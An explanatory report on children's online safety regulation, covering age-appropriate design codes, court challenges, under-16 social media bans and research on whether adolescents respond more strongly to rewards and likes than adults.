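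Maryland's code, in force since October 2024, follows the UK and California in limiting profiling by default and relying on children's best interests. NetChoice sued over it in February 2025. Sugue's report names the states where NetChoice says courts have blocked or halted similar laws, and Maryland is not among them.

Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, instead gives minors tools to control design features and recommendations, so more depends on how they use them. It also makes it harder for companies to claim they didn't know a user's age. Under the definitions in Counsel Stack's *Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act*, a company whose advertising system classes a user as 14 can't rely on her claim to be 19. The legislature adopted amendments on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act*.

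### The 2027 model code

On 3 December 2026, EPIC and Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition, released a model bill that state legislators can adapt. Companies would have to turn off addictive feeds and other harmful features by default for all users, including adults. A company would check a user's age only if that user asked for one of these features. EPIC expects this to make age checks unnecessary in many cases, which removes much of the objection that protecting a 14-year-old means checking everyone's ID. But platforms earn more from feeds that hold people's attention, so they would have a strong reason to urge every adult to request one, and each request would require an age check.

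EPIC's model code builds on a version from earlier in the year. Under that version, adults could ask for feeds based on tracking, and large companies would have to assess new features for the risk of compulsive use (EPIC, 2026). The annotated text, EPIC's *Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2026), lets legislators pick the protections they want and keeps the parts separate, so that a court can block one without blocking the others. A separate model bill, which EPIC published with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, covers chatbots. New Jersey and Illinois have since enacted laws with provisions from the first version of the code.

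| Instrument | Ages | Services | Engagement-based ranking | Chatbots | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Under 18 | Online services children are likely to use | Profiling off by default, with exceptions | Covered, with no rules of their own | In force since 2020 |
| EU Article 28 guidelines | Under 18 | Platforms open to minors, except micro and small firms | Stated choices count for more than watch time | Safeguards for AI features within platforms | Published in 2025; not binding |
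| EU KIDS Act | Under 18 | Social media, video, games, app stores, chatbots | Would ban feeds based on profiling | Limits on simulated relationships and memory | Proposal |
| California code | Under 18 | Online services children are likely to use | Limits on default profiling, which a court has blocked | No separate rules | Partly enforceable |
| Vermont code | Under 18 | Online services minors are likely to use, with exemptions | Limits on tailoring with a minor's data | No separate rules | Starts 1 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
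| Maryland code | Under 18 | Online products children are likely to use | Limits on default profiling | No separate rules | In force since 2024; NetChoice has sued |
| Nebraska code | Under 18 | Online services that know a user is a minor | Controls for the minor | No separate rules in the 2025 act | In force since January 2026; amended in April |
| 2027 model code | Restrictions lifted only for adults | For each state to define | Addictive feeds off for everyone until an adult asks | Separate model bill | Not law |

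### What the codes have changed

Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, produced the best-known count of product changes in *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024). He wrote it for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre run by the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, whose founder campaigned for the UK code. Wood reviewed announcements by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap and found 128 changes to protect children's privacy and safety between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year companies had to comply with the code.

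Some of that year's changes applied even to users who never adjusted a setting. TikTok and Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. The timing and the close match with the code's standards are decent evidence that the code contributed, especially since the companies had earned money from the old defaults for years. But the companies were also under pressure from American politicians in 2021 and could expect new European rules, and they seldom gave a single cause in their announcements. The count also treats a new help page as equal to a new default.

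A count of announced changes doesn't show whether children sleep better or feel more in control as a result. That would be hard to find out, because companies introduced many of the changes worldwide, so British teenagers can't easily be compared with teenagers elsewhere who kept the old product. The deadline also fell during the pandemic, which itself changed how much time young people spent online. Years after TikTok began to limit evening notifications, many American teenagers who use it still told Pew that it hurts their sleep. More might have said so without the limits, but a single survey can't show whether they would have.

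The companies could produce better evidence. They routinely test new features on a random group of users. They could test a feed without autoplay in the same way and publish the effect on night-time use. The independent audits in the EU proposal would be a natural place to ask for this.

### Whether "best interests" is too vague

In the California case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the profiling limits because terms such as "best interests", "well-being" and "materially detrimental" don't make clear to companies what the law forbids. California argued that family courts have long applied a best-interests standard. Cooley explains that the judges were not persuaded because a family court decides about one child after hearing the facts, whereas a company has to decide in advance for millions of children without knowing their circumstances. The same ranking change may help one child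 find friends with a shared hobby and keep another up until 2 a.m. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warns that other states' codes use the same terms and may face similar challenges. Courts in Maryland and Vermont are in other federal circuits, though, so they don't have to follow the ruling.

Defenders of a broad standard can answer that a vague duty becomes clearer with use. The ICO publishes guidance and can talk to a company before fining it, and British companies have operated under open-ended data protection principles for decades. A broad duty also covers features invented after the law passed, as the UK code covers ChatGPT.

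The newer laws and codes mostly answer the objection by being specific. If a law bans autoplay or notifications during sleeping hours, engineers know exactly what to remove, and no one has to work out the best interests of a whole generation first. But a company can remove the listed features and build something just as hard to stop using. Vermont puts a general duty in the law and a list of practices in rules that the attorney general can update, which seems a sensible compromise, provided the rules are precise enough to follow.

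### Whether design codes regulate speech

NetChoice also objects that the codes violate the First Amendment. It argues that choosing which videos to show and in what order is editing, so a state that dictates the order interferes with speech. In Vermont, according to Sugue, NetChoice argues that the law would make online services police speech, limit what users can read and intrude on decisions that belong to parents. The Ninth Circuit accepted part of this argument when it blocked California's duty to assess and reduce risks, because the duty would have required companies to judge whether their content might harm children and then act on that judgment.

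EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* replies that such laws regulate data and design regardless of content. A rule against notifications at night applies equally to a chess club and a prank channel. This argument is convincing for notifications and autoplay but less so for ranking, because a rule about how a feed chooses videos affects which ones a teenager sees, even if the rule doesn't mention any topic.

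Another California law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. In August 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reported that a federal judge had refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech. Meta, Google and TikTok had asked for the block, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected speech.

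The same Supreme Court decision made it harder to strike down an entire law. A challenger must show everything the law applies to and then prove that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest. In the California case, the state argued that its code may also cover ride-sharing, ticketing and payment services, which have little to do with publishing, and the Ninth Circuit faulted NetChoice for not addressing these examples. Much of the code therefore survives for now because NetChoice hasn't made the required showing, but a single company could still win a narrower challenge over its own feed.

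The argument that a feed only mirrors a teenager's existing interests may help regulators in court, but it fits badly with their reasons for acting. If it were true, there would be less cause to worry about how the feed affects preferences she is still forming. To claim that the feed is protected speech, a platform's lawyers have to argue that the company chooses what to show her, which makes it harder for them to say that she is only getting what she wants.

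## The case for delaying access until a set age

Redesigning social media takes years. A girl who was 12 when California passed its design code is 16 now, and courts still block parts of it. Supporters of a minimum age would keep children off the platforms until they are 15 or 16, so that they aren't using them while companies and regulators fight over the redesign.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued for delaying access until 16 in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. Australia's government acted first, with an under-16 law that has been in force since December 2025. The UK government announced an under-16 ban in June 2026. France adopted an under-15 ban that summer, and in September the European Commission proposed age tiers for the whole EU.

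### The argument step by step

The case has five premises, although not every supporter relies on all of them.

1. Repeated experiences shape people more in early adolescence than later on.
2. Social media, as companies now design it, harms many users of that age.
3. Companies have had years to make their products safe and haven't done enough.
4. One family can't leave alone, because its child would lose touch with classmates who stay.
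5. A set age is a fair and familiar rule for a risky product when nobody can test each child's maturity.

Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, argued for an age limit of 16 in the House of Lords in January 2026 on the grounds that teenagers are most open to influence between 13 and 15 (Parallel Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2026). A delay also gives children whose preferences are still forming more time to find out what they like without a feed, so they have more to compare it with at 16. But if experiences at 13 shape children more, that includes good experiences. A video that gets a child interested in chess may matter more at 13 than at 17. A sensitive period also doesn't justify a limit of 16 by itself, since a ban would end too early if the period lasted until 20.

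Governments differ in how sure they sound about harm. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called her child safety panel's report "the evidence we have been waiting for" in a July 2026 Commission statement. British ministers were more cautious in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's progress statement on the ban. They concede that excessive use is associated with poor mental health but that nobody yet knows whether one causes the other. Their expert panel's preliminary view is that the negative effects are small on average across the population, with known harms among high-risk individuals. The government is acting anyway, on the principle that it should step in if something "looks like it could cause real harm". That principle is reasonable when waiting could do serious harm and acting would do little, so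 the case for a ban depends heavily on what children would lose under it.

The evidence that companies have done too little is stronger. "Tech giants had their chance and failed", according to the UK government's *Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move*. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, found that none of the major services had committed to changes on the scale needed to reduce children's exposure to harmful content. In June ministers also gave industry three months to plan how to stop children taking or sharing nude images on phones. In September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the Commons that Apple's and Google's plans fell short, and she promised a law, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records.

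But companies that didn't redesign voluntarily might do so under a binding code, and the EU's strictest design duties are only a proposal. An age limit would also rely on the same regulators to police the same companies. By June, Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations under existing online safety law and issued a little over £4 million in fines, which is tiny next to the revenue of a company like Meta.

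To support a set age, British ministers compare social media to alcohol. A barman checks a customer's age rather than how well she can hold her drink, because checking age is quick and everyone knows the rule. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a video company can turn off autoplay immediately, while a distiller can't make whisky safe for a 14-year-old.

Some of the new rules also use an age limit to force redesign. In the EU draft, as Dreyer explains, the limit applies to services with risky features, such as feeds based on profiling or contact from strangers. Every large platform now has at least one such feature, but a platform that removed them all could in principle stay open to 13-year-olds. Von der Leyen's panel had recommended keeping under-13s off social media until companies make it safe (Cook and Chan, 2026, *Europe to social media platforms*).

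### Why one family can't leave alone

Suppose five 14-year-old girls are friends and all use the same app. Each girl's parents think it leaves her 5 points a week worse off, because the lost sleep and homework outweigh the fun she gets from it. A girl who stays off loses 2 points for every friend still on it, because she misses jokes and plans. Her parents compare the two losses.

| Friends still on the app | Cost of staying off | Cost of being on | Better choice |
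|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | On |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | On |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Off |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Off |

When all five girls are on the app, each loses 5 points. If one family takes its daughter off, she loses 8, so the family lets her back on. If two families leave together, their daughters are still worse off than if they had stayed, because each has three friends on the app and loses 6. If three families leave together, each of their daughters loses only 4. The other two families then gain by leaving as well, and all five girls lose nothing, which every family prefers but none can achieve alone.

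Three sets of parents can agree to delay their children's access to an app. Agreement is much harder across a whole school, where friendships cross classes and sports teams, but a law applies to everyone at once. The law can work without perfect compliance. In a group of five girls, if two get round it, the other three are still better off without the app, but if three do, the remaining two will want to join them. Compliance therefore matters a lot, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges research showing that many Australian children have kept their accounts.

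The result also depends on the 5 points. If the app did each girl more good than harm while her friends were on it, there would be no trap, and a ban would make all five worse off. Haidt and his colleagues give evidence that many parents feel forced to give in, which suggests that the trap is real for some families. But parents and daughters would fill in the table differently, since 40% of children in the UK government's consultation thought the benefits of social media outweigh the risks, compared with 11% in the parents' consultation.

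### What the laws and proposals cover

| | Age limit | Services | AI assistants and companions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | Social media, including TikTok, YouTube and Instagram | Outside the criteria for social media | In force since December 2025 |
| UK | 16 | Same model as Australia | No limit for general assistants; 18 for sexual chatbots | Announced; due in spring 2027 |
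| EU KIDS Act | 15, with limited accounts at 13 and 14 | Social networks and video platforms | Design duties but no age limit | Proposal |

The British progress statement sets out the criteria applied by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A service must have social interaction between users as a significant purpose, let users connect and post, and have a recommender or certain other features, such as an endless feed. The commissioner considered that ten services met these criteria. Messaging, gaming, education and health services are exempt.

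The UK plans to copy this model with stricter age checks. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, promised the first regulations by the end of the year and said the government does not intend to include WhatsApp or Signal.

The EU draft gives parents a larger role. Children aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts created by their parents, who could approve each new contact. They could use an account for at most an hour a day, a limit their parents could shorten but not extend. Dreyer describes the cap as applying to each service, so a child with accounts on three services could still spend three hours a day. Children under 13 could not have social network accounts, though video platforms made for young children could offer restricted access through a parent's account. The age limit covers only accounts, so a 12-year-old could still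 watch whatever a site shows to people who haven't logged in. Smalley (2026) points out in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the proposals need the support of the European Parliament and member states to become law.

France was the first EU country to adopt a ban and planned to start enforcing it in September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported plans for a limit of 16 in Spain, 15 in Denmark and Slovenia, and 14 in Austria. The European Parliament wants a limit of 16 across the EU. Teenagers' brains presumably don't differ much between these countries, so the exact age is a political compromise.

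The Australian, British and proposed EU age limits would all let a 14-year-old use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. A chatbot falls outside the Australian criteria because the child is talking to software, not to another user. British ministers chose not to require age checks for general assistants, and parents and children in the consultation ranked finding information and help with learning as the main benefits of chatbots. Under-18s will lose access to chatbots built for sexual relationships and to sexually explicit features elsewhere. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's July response to the consultation added compulsory breaks for under-18s, but the length and frequency of the breaks are still undecided. The response also left open the possibility of banning children from using chatbots that give dangerous mental health advice.

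Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reported that the EU proposal would switch off AI chatbots for minors. According to Dreyer's account of the draft text, however, the minimum ages for accounts apply only to social networks and video platforms, while chatbots are subject to design requirements. A European Parliament committee had asked for more, including a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

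Treating assistants differently from social media makes some sense, because one family can more easily opt out of assistants on its own. But early vulnerability is as good a reason to worry about an AI companion as about a social media feed, and a 14-year-old who loses Instagram may spend the evening with a companion instead.

### Maturity, isolation and practice

A fixed age treats a careful 14-year-old the same as a reckless one. Supporters can accept this and reply that otherwise someone has to decide case by case, usually a parent under pressure from what other families allow. A fixed age helps parents who want to say no. The British government says its ban will "put power back in parents' hands", but a mother who thinks her 15-year-old is ready would lose the power to say yes. The EU's limited accounts leave parents of 13- and 14-year-olds some of that choice.

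The objection that a ban would cut some teenagers off from support is harder to answer. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, and the Molly Rose Foundation, a youth suicide prevention charity, have warned that a blanket ban could isolate disabled and LGBTQIA teenagers in particular (TechRadar, 2026). One young person told the British consultation that social media helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe when they can't come out to anyone in real life. Ministers reply that news, games and messaging will remain available and that they will expand youth clubs and other activities. They also cite research that girls and children with additional needs are more likely to have bad experiences online.

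Messaging keeps a teenager in touch with people he already knows, but a gay 14-year-old in a village may not know anyone like himself. The UK also plans to stop under-16s from communicating with strangers in games, so he wouldn't be able to meet people there either. He could still find a helpline or an advice website, but neither would give him friends. He is like the exception in the table of five girls, who gains from being online whatever her classmates do.

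A ban could also leave users without practice. Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s* describes this as a "digital cliff-edge", at which a 16-year-old with no experience of social media suddenly gets full access. Lord Nash saw the delay as a few more years in which to gain judgment, not as a cliff edge. Scrolling at 13 may not teach anyone to stop at 16, just as few parents think that drinking at 13 teaches moderation. But driving better supports the case for practice, because learners drive with an instructor before they drive alone.

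The UK will require platforms to apply default restrictions for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Platforms will have to block access from midnight to 6 a.m. and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds, but teenagers will be able to change all of these settings. Ministers cite an Ofcom experiment with a mock platform, in which 95% of participants still had their default safety settings on at the end, but admit that people may behave differently on a real one. A 17-year-old talking with friends just before midnight has a much better reason to change the setting than someone taking part in a test.

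Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, thinks children will quickly find a way round any ban. JURIST's *EU Commission announces age-based restrictions for minors across social media platforms* (2026) also quotes her objection that a ban makes children responsible for harm that governments and companies should prevent. The British and EU plans put the legal duty on companies, but a child still loses her account if the company would rather exclude her than redesign its product.

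### Where the three views part

Supporters of family choice, redesign and delay disagree on four points, including whether adolescents are more easily drawn in than adults. If a feed holds a 14-year-old's attention about as strongly as a 30-year-old's, there is less reason for an age limit and more reason for design rules that protect everyone. If it holds the 14-year-old's attention much more strongly, her own choices are weaker evidence of what is good for her.

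People also disagree about whether use harms young users and, if so, how many. Delay is easiest to justify if the harm is widespread or severe. If most of the harm falls on a small group, the targeted safeguards that Ambrose favours look better. Redesign makes most sense if the harm comes from particular features, such as autoplay at midnight, that a company can remove without removing the rest.

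Better data won't settle whose judgment of a teenager's interests should count. In the British consultation, 90% of parents wanted a minimum age of at least 16 for social media, but only 19% of children and young people supported that age for all platforms. Respondents chose to take part, and a poll cited by TechRadar found that three quarters of parents backed a ban, but the gap between the generations is still wide. A teenager may know better than her parents what her friendships are worth to her, while they may be better judges of how she behaves after five hours of sleep.

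Safeguards can fail in practice because parents may leave controls switched off, teenagers can override defaults, and children can lie about their age. Someone who believes social media harms most 14-year-olds could still oppose a ban if she expected it to push them onto worse sites. A night-time default restricts use so little that even someone who doubts the harm could support it.

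## Whether adolescents respond more strongly to reward than adults

The dual-systems account of adolescence is the usual scientific reason for thinking that a feed has a stronger pull on a 14-year-old than on her parents. Two psychology laboratories proposed it in 2008, Laurence Steinberg's at Temple University and Casey's at Cornell. By about 15, adolescents do as well as adults on tests of logic and of judging risk. The laboratories therefore explained teenage recklessness by two brain systems that mature at different speeds, rather than by poor reasoning, as many psychologists had.

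In the dual systems model, one brain system makes people pursue rewards and another restrains impulses. The first centres on the striatum, deep in the brain, and becomes more responsive around puberty, probably because of hormones. The second relies largely on outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and improves slowly. On this account, a 15-year-old is strongly drawn to the next video and has trouble resisting it. Shulman, Smith and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence in *The Dual Systems Model*, but they come from Steinberg's laboratory, so they were also defending the model.

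Several versions of the theory exist, and they differ on reward sensitivity, meaning how strongly a person's brain, mood or behaviour responds to a reward or the prospect of one.

| Version | Response to reward | Self-control | A 16-year-old compared with an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinberg | Rises in early adolescence, falls in early adulthood | Improves into the twenties | Stronger response, less restraint |
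| Casey and colleagues | Rises until mid-adolescence, then stays level | Improves into the twenties | Similar response, less restraint |
| Luna and Wright | Rises, then falls | Levels off in mid-adolescence | Stronger response, similar restraint |

On Casey's account, adults are about as drawn to a feed late at night as teenagers are but are better at resisting it, so teenagers mainly need help stopping. If Steinberg is right that the reward is stronger for teenagers, there is more reason to change what the feed offers or to keep them off it.

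### The evidence for a peak in adolescence

Some of the better behavioural evidence comes from a card game. The computer picks one of four decks and the player decides whether to play or pass. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it. Players aged 14 to 21 learned to play the winning decks faster than 10- to 13-year-olds or adults aged 22 to 25. Researchers later found the same result in more than 5,000 people in 11 countries.

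*Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking* (Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues, 2017) used the same international sample, aged 10 to 30, to study sensation seeking, the appetite for new and intense experiences. Sensation seeking peaked at 19, while self-regulation kept improving until between 23 and 26. The peak comes three years after a social media age limit of 16 would end, but it isn't obvious that sensation seeking has much to do with feeds, since watching prank clips in bed isn't thrilling in the way that driving too fast is.

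In a brain-imaging study of 299 people aged 8 to 27 that Shulman and colleagues describe, part of the striatum responded to winning money most strongly in mid-adolescence. Studies that scan people as they receive a reward consistently find a stronger response in adolescents than in adults. Results conflict when people are only waiting for a possible reward, and a handful of studies have found a weaker response in adolescents. The signal that comes before the reward may partly explain the conflicting results. Adolescents tend to respond more strongly than adults when the signal means a reward is likely, but there is no consistent pattern when it means only that a reward is possible.

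A girl who opens Instagram and finds 40 likes is receiving a reward, but when she swipes to see whether the next video is any good, she is waiting for one that may not come. The imaging evidence is therefore weakest for swiping, the behaviour that worries people most about video feeds.

Critics have objected to the model almost from the start. In *Arrested development?*, Pfeifer and Allen (2012) argued that newer findings don't fit the intuitive picture of a controlling system holding an emotional one in check. In their review, Shulman and colleagues accept that the model is an oversimplification but defend it as a useful one. Van den Bos and Eppinger also treat it as a heuristic in their commentary on that review.

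Another objection is that many risky behaviours peak after adolescence. Binge drinking, for example, is most common in the early twenties. Shulman and colleagues reply that 21-year-olds have more opportunity to take these risks, and predict that 15-year-olds would drink and crash more if the law let them buy alcohol and drive. That prediction is unlikely to be tested directly. Laboratory games give adolescents and adults the same opportunity, but the results are mixed. Adolescents take more risks than adults in some games, and age makes no difference in others. In one game, adolescents took fewer risks than adults when they knew the odds and more when they didn't.

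### Calm decisions and heated ones

Much of the disagreement stems from the conditions in which people decide. In one card game, adolescents took more risks than adults in an emotionally arousing version but not in a calm one. Friends have a similar effect. When Steinberg's laboratory scanned people during a guessing game that involved no risk, the adolescents' striatum responded more strongly to winning than the adults' did, but only when their peers were watching. In other experiments, the presence of peers led adolescents to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

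If this is right, a teenager's response to reward depends partly on the situation she is in. That matters for social media, where friends are nearly always present in some form.

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, compared how cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity vary with age. They tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Each person spent two hours on computer tasks and questionnaires, and the researchers combined the results into a score for each trait. The cognitive score covered memory and verbal fluency. The psychosocial score covered resistance to peer pressure, willingness to wait for a larger reward, avoidance of losing decks in the card game, and how long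 a person paused before the first move in a puzzle.

Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a "maturity gap." They propose a legal age of perhaps 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or later for decisions where these are likely to distort judgment.

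Adolescents make both calm and pressured decisions when they use recommenders and assistants. A 16-year-old who goes through her settings on a Sunday afternoon and decides that the app should lock at 11 p.m. is reasoning calmly, and on this evidence she can do that about as well as an adult. She is under pressure at 12:40 a.m. with a friend's message on the screen, as is a girl who asks for a finished essay 15 minutes before the deadline. A product could let the 16-year-old loosen her limit whenever she likes but delay the change until the next day, which would respect her judgment while allowing for her immaturity. The effect of Britain's planned midnight block for 16- and 17-year-olds would depend heavily on whether they can switch it off at midnight.

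The ages are less certain than they seem. Psychosocial maturity rose with age in nine countries but showed no age pattern in Jordan or Kenya. In the United States it rose through the teens and levelled off in the twenties. Across the whole sample, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in maturity scores. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, but many 15-year-olds evidently scored higher than many 25-year-olds. Icenogle and colleagues also tested each person only once, so they compared people of different ages rather than tracking how each person changed. They think developmental science should inform age limits but not dictate them.

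### How likes affect teenagers and adults

Adolescents can use the same social media apps as adults, though they can't buy alcohol, so differences in opportunity are less of a problem when comparing the two groups' behavior on social media. In *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) compared 16,613 Instagram users who had published about 1.7 million posts. The researchers estimated that 7,718 of the users were aged 13 to 19 and 8,895 were in their thirties.

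The researchers used a reinforcement learning model, which is a mathematical description of how a person or animal adjusts to rewards. In its simplest form, such a model tracks how many likes a user expects:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (likes received − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the surprise. Suppose a girl and her father both expect 30 likes for a photo and get 10, a surprise of −20. If the girl's learning rate is 0.3, her expectation falls by 0.3 × 20 = 6, to 24. If her father's is 0.1, his falls by 2, to 28. After two more photos with 10 likes each, she expects about 17 and he expects about 25. Her expectation would also rise faster than his if the likes came back. Someone whose social world changes every term has good reason to adjust quickly, so a high learning rate isn't a defect in itself.

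A posting record contains the number of likes and the time between posts, but not the user's expectations, so da Silva Pinho and colleagues fitted a model of how long she waits before posting again. Posting quickly takes effort, because she has to open the app and make something, while posting slowly means missing likes. When she posts sooner than last time, the model shortens her typical wait if her likes, minus the effort and the missed likes, exceed her average, and lengthens it if they fall short. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and a separate parameter, the effort cost, sets how much the effort discourages quick posting.

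The average learning rate was 0.0009 for teenagers and 0.0006 for adults. These numbers are far below 0.3 because they scale changes in waiting time and aren't a share of the surprise. The effort costs were 81 and 78, too close to count as different, so the teenagers' stronger response wasn't just due to posting being easier for them.

Before rounding, the teenagers' learning rate was 44% higher than the adults', but users of the same age varied so much that the averages were only 0.08 standard deviations apart. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference. A rank-based test in the supplement, da Silva Pinho (2024), *Supplementary Materials for Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, implies that a randomly chosen teenager from the sample would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen adult about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a version of the model where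 each extra like can be worth less than the one before, the gap grew only to 0.11 standard deviations.

The true gap could be bigger than the measured one, because noise in the method makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The researchers first simulated users whose learning rates they knew and checked whether the model could recover those rates. The correlation between true and recovered rates was only 0.18, so the estimate for any one person is close to useless, although the model did detect the difference between the groups.

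Other features of the data could exaggerate the role of age. The teenagers averaged 208 likes per post and the adults 97, even though the teenagers had fewer followers. As da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out, a teenager's followers may also be more representative of the people she sees every day, in which case a missing like would matter more to her than to an equally sensitive adult. The records date from 2014 and 2015, years before Instagram added its short-video feed. They also cover only posting, so the model leaves out teenagers who watch without posting.

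The teenagers were more sensitive to likes but posted less often than the adults, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3. The researchers expect young users to engage more when likes are plentiful and to disengage faster when likes decline.

Research on Twitter suggests that likes don't encourage everyone to post. Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 users in three datasets, two of which covered only adults. They tested whether users posted more on the day after getting more likes than usual. Users did in the largest dataset, but in another the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and in the third they posted slightly less. Likes encouraged posting more strongly in people with depressive symptoms, but those effects were also small. Mirea and colleagues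 chose not to fit a learning model like the Instagram one and describe doing so as "challenging" because posting data are so noisy.

On this evidence, a typical 15-year-old and a typical 35-year-old respond to likes in much the same way, while responses vary widely within each age group. This is weak support for an age limit and better support for changing how likes work for everybody. Instagram has let users hide like counts since 2021. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues want platforms to go further and shift the emphasis away from likes, and want young people to learn to manage their feelings about feedback.

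### What a drop in likes does to mood

A teenager who gets fewer likes may feel worse but post as often as before, so da Silva Pinho and colleagues also ran an experiment on mood, with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40. For 14 minutes, participants scrolled through memes on a mock platform and chose some to post from sets of six. The likes were real and came from 40 people who had rated the memes beforehand. The memes on offer had 28 to 34 likes each in the first half and 6 to 18 in the second. Participants rated their mood from 1 to 100 at the start, in the middle and at the end.

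When the likes fell, the adolescents' mood dropped by 6.0 points on average and the adults' by 2.7. By the end, the adolescents felt 5.3 points worse than at the start, while the adults felt 1.2 points better. The researchers had also expected adolescents to post less after the likes fell, but they detected no change in the adolescents' behaviour, at least within a quarter of an hour. A platform that logs only behaviour would therefore not have detected the drop in mood.

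Everyone had the half with more likes first, and no group got a steady number of likes. Boredom may therefore explain part of the drop, and a 17-year-old looking at memes could get bored sooner than a 35-year-old. Most of the adolescents were also female, while most of the adults were male. The supplement gives the results separately by sex.

| Group | Average fall in mood when likes dropped |
|---|---|
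| Adolescent girls and women (54) | 9.1 points |
| Adolescent boys and men (32) | 1.3 points |
| Adult women (35) | 2.2 points |
| Adult men (67) | 3.0 points |

If each sex counted equally, adolescents would have lost about 5.2 points and adults 2.6, so the sex imbalance doesn't explain the result. But the whole gap comes from the female adolescents, as the male adolescents lost less than the adult men. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues found no reliable sex difference in their own test and warn that the groups were too small and unbalanced to settle the matter. If a larger study confirmed the pattern, it would be misleading to summarize it as "adolescents are more sensitive to likes."

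### What brain scans add

For their last study, da Silva Pinho and colleagues scanned the brains of 96 people aged 18 to 24 who had shared their Instagram histories. The histories went back 5.7 years on average, to a first post at about age 14. The researchers fitted the same learning model to these posts and found that the size of several brain regions helped to predict a person's learning rate. These regions included the putamen, part of the striatum, and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Amygdala size also helped to predict social anxiety and problematic social media use.

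This exploratory study searched 83 brain regions and had no older comparison group, so it can't show that young people are more sensitive than adults. It measured brain tissue volume only once, after years of use. Differences in the amygdala may have affected how people responded to likes, years of likes may have changed the amygdala, or neither may be true.

Repeated scans are better suited to questions about development. In *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media*, Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023) followed 169 pupils from three schools in rural North Carolina, scanning them yearly up to three times from about age 12 or 13. At the start, the pupils reported how many times a day they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The researchers classed the 56 who checked more than 15 times a day in total as habitual checkers. Another 79 checked each platform less than once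 a day.

In the scanner, the pupils saw a signal, waited, and pressed a button as fast as they could when a target appeared. On some rounds a fast press earned them a picture of a happy teenage face, and on others it let them avoid an angry one. Maza and colleagues measured brain activity after the signal, while the pupils were waiting to find out which face they would get.

At 12, the habitual checkers had a weaker response in the striatum, the amygdala and nearby regions than the pupils who rarely checked. Over the next two years, the response rose in the habitual checkers and fell in the pupils who rarely checked. Earlier research had suggested that a decline is normal at this age. The pattern was the same for happy and angry faces, so it reflects sensitivity to social feedback in general rather than specifically to reward.

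Maza and colleagues don't claim that checking Instagram made these children's brains more sensitive. The groups already differed at the first scan, so the difference in their brains may have come first and led some of them to check more. A third factor, such as early puberty, could also produce both. A girl who enters puberty early may start checking her phone sooner because her friends are older, and puberty itself changes how the striatum responds to reward. The researchers also asked about checking only once, so a boy who got his first phone at 13 and checked it often from then on would still count as someone who rarely checks.

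The scans also don't show that a rising response is bad for anyone. Maza and colleagues suggest that it may lead to compulsive checking in some pupils, while for others it may be an "adaptive behavior" that helps them get by in a digital world. More activity in the amygdala isn't itself a symptom, so to find out whether it matters, researchers would have to link it to something in the pupils' lives, such as lost sleep or trouble concentrating.

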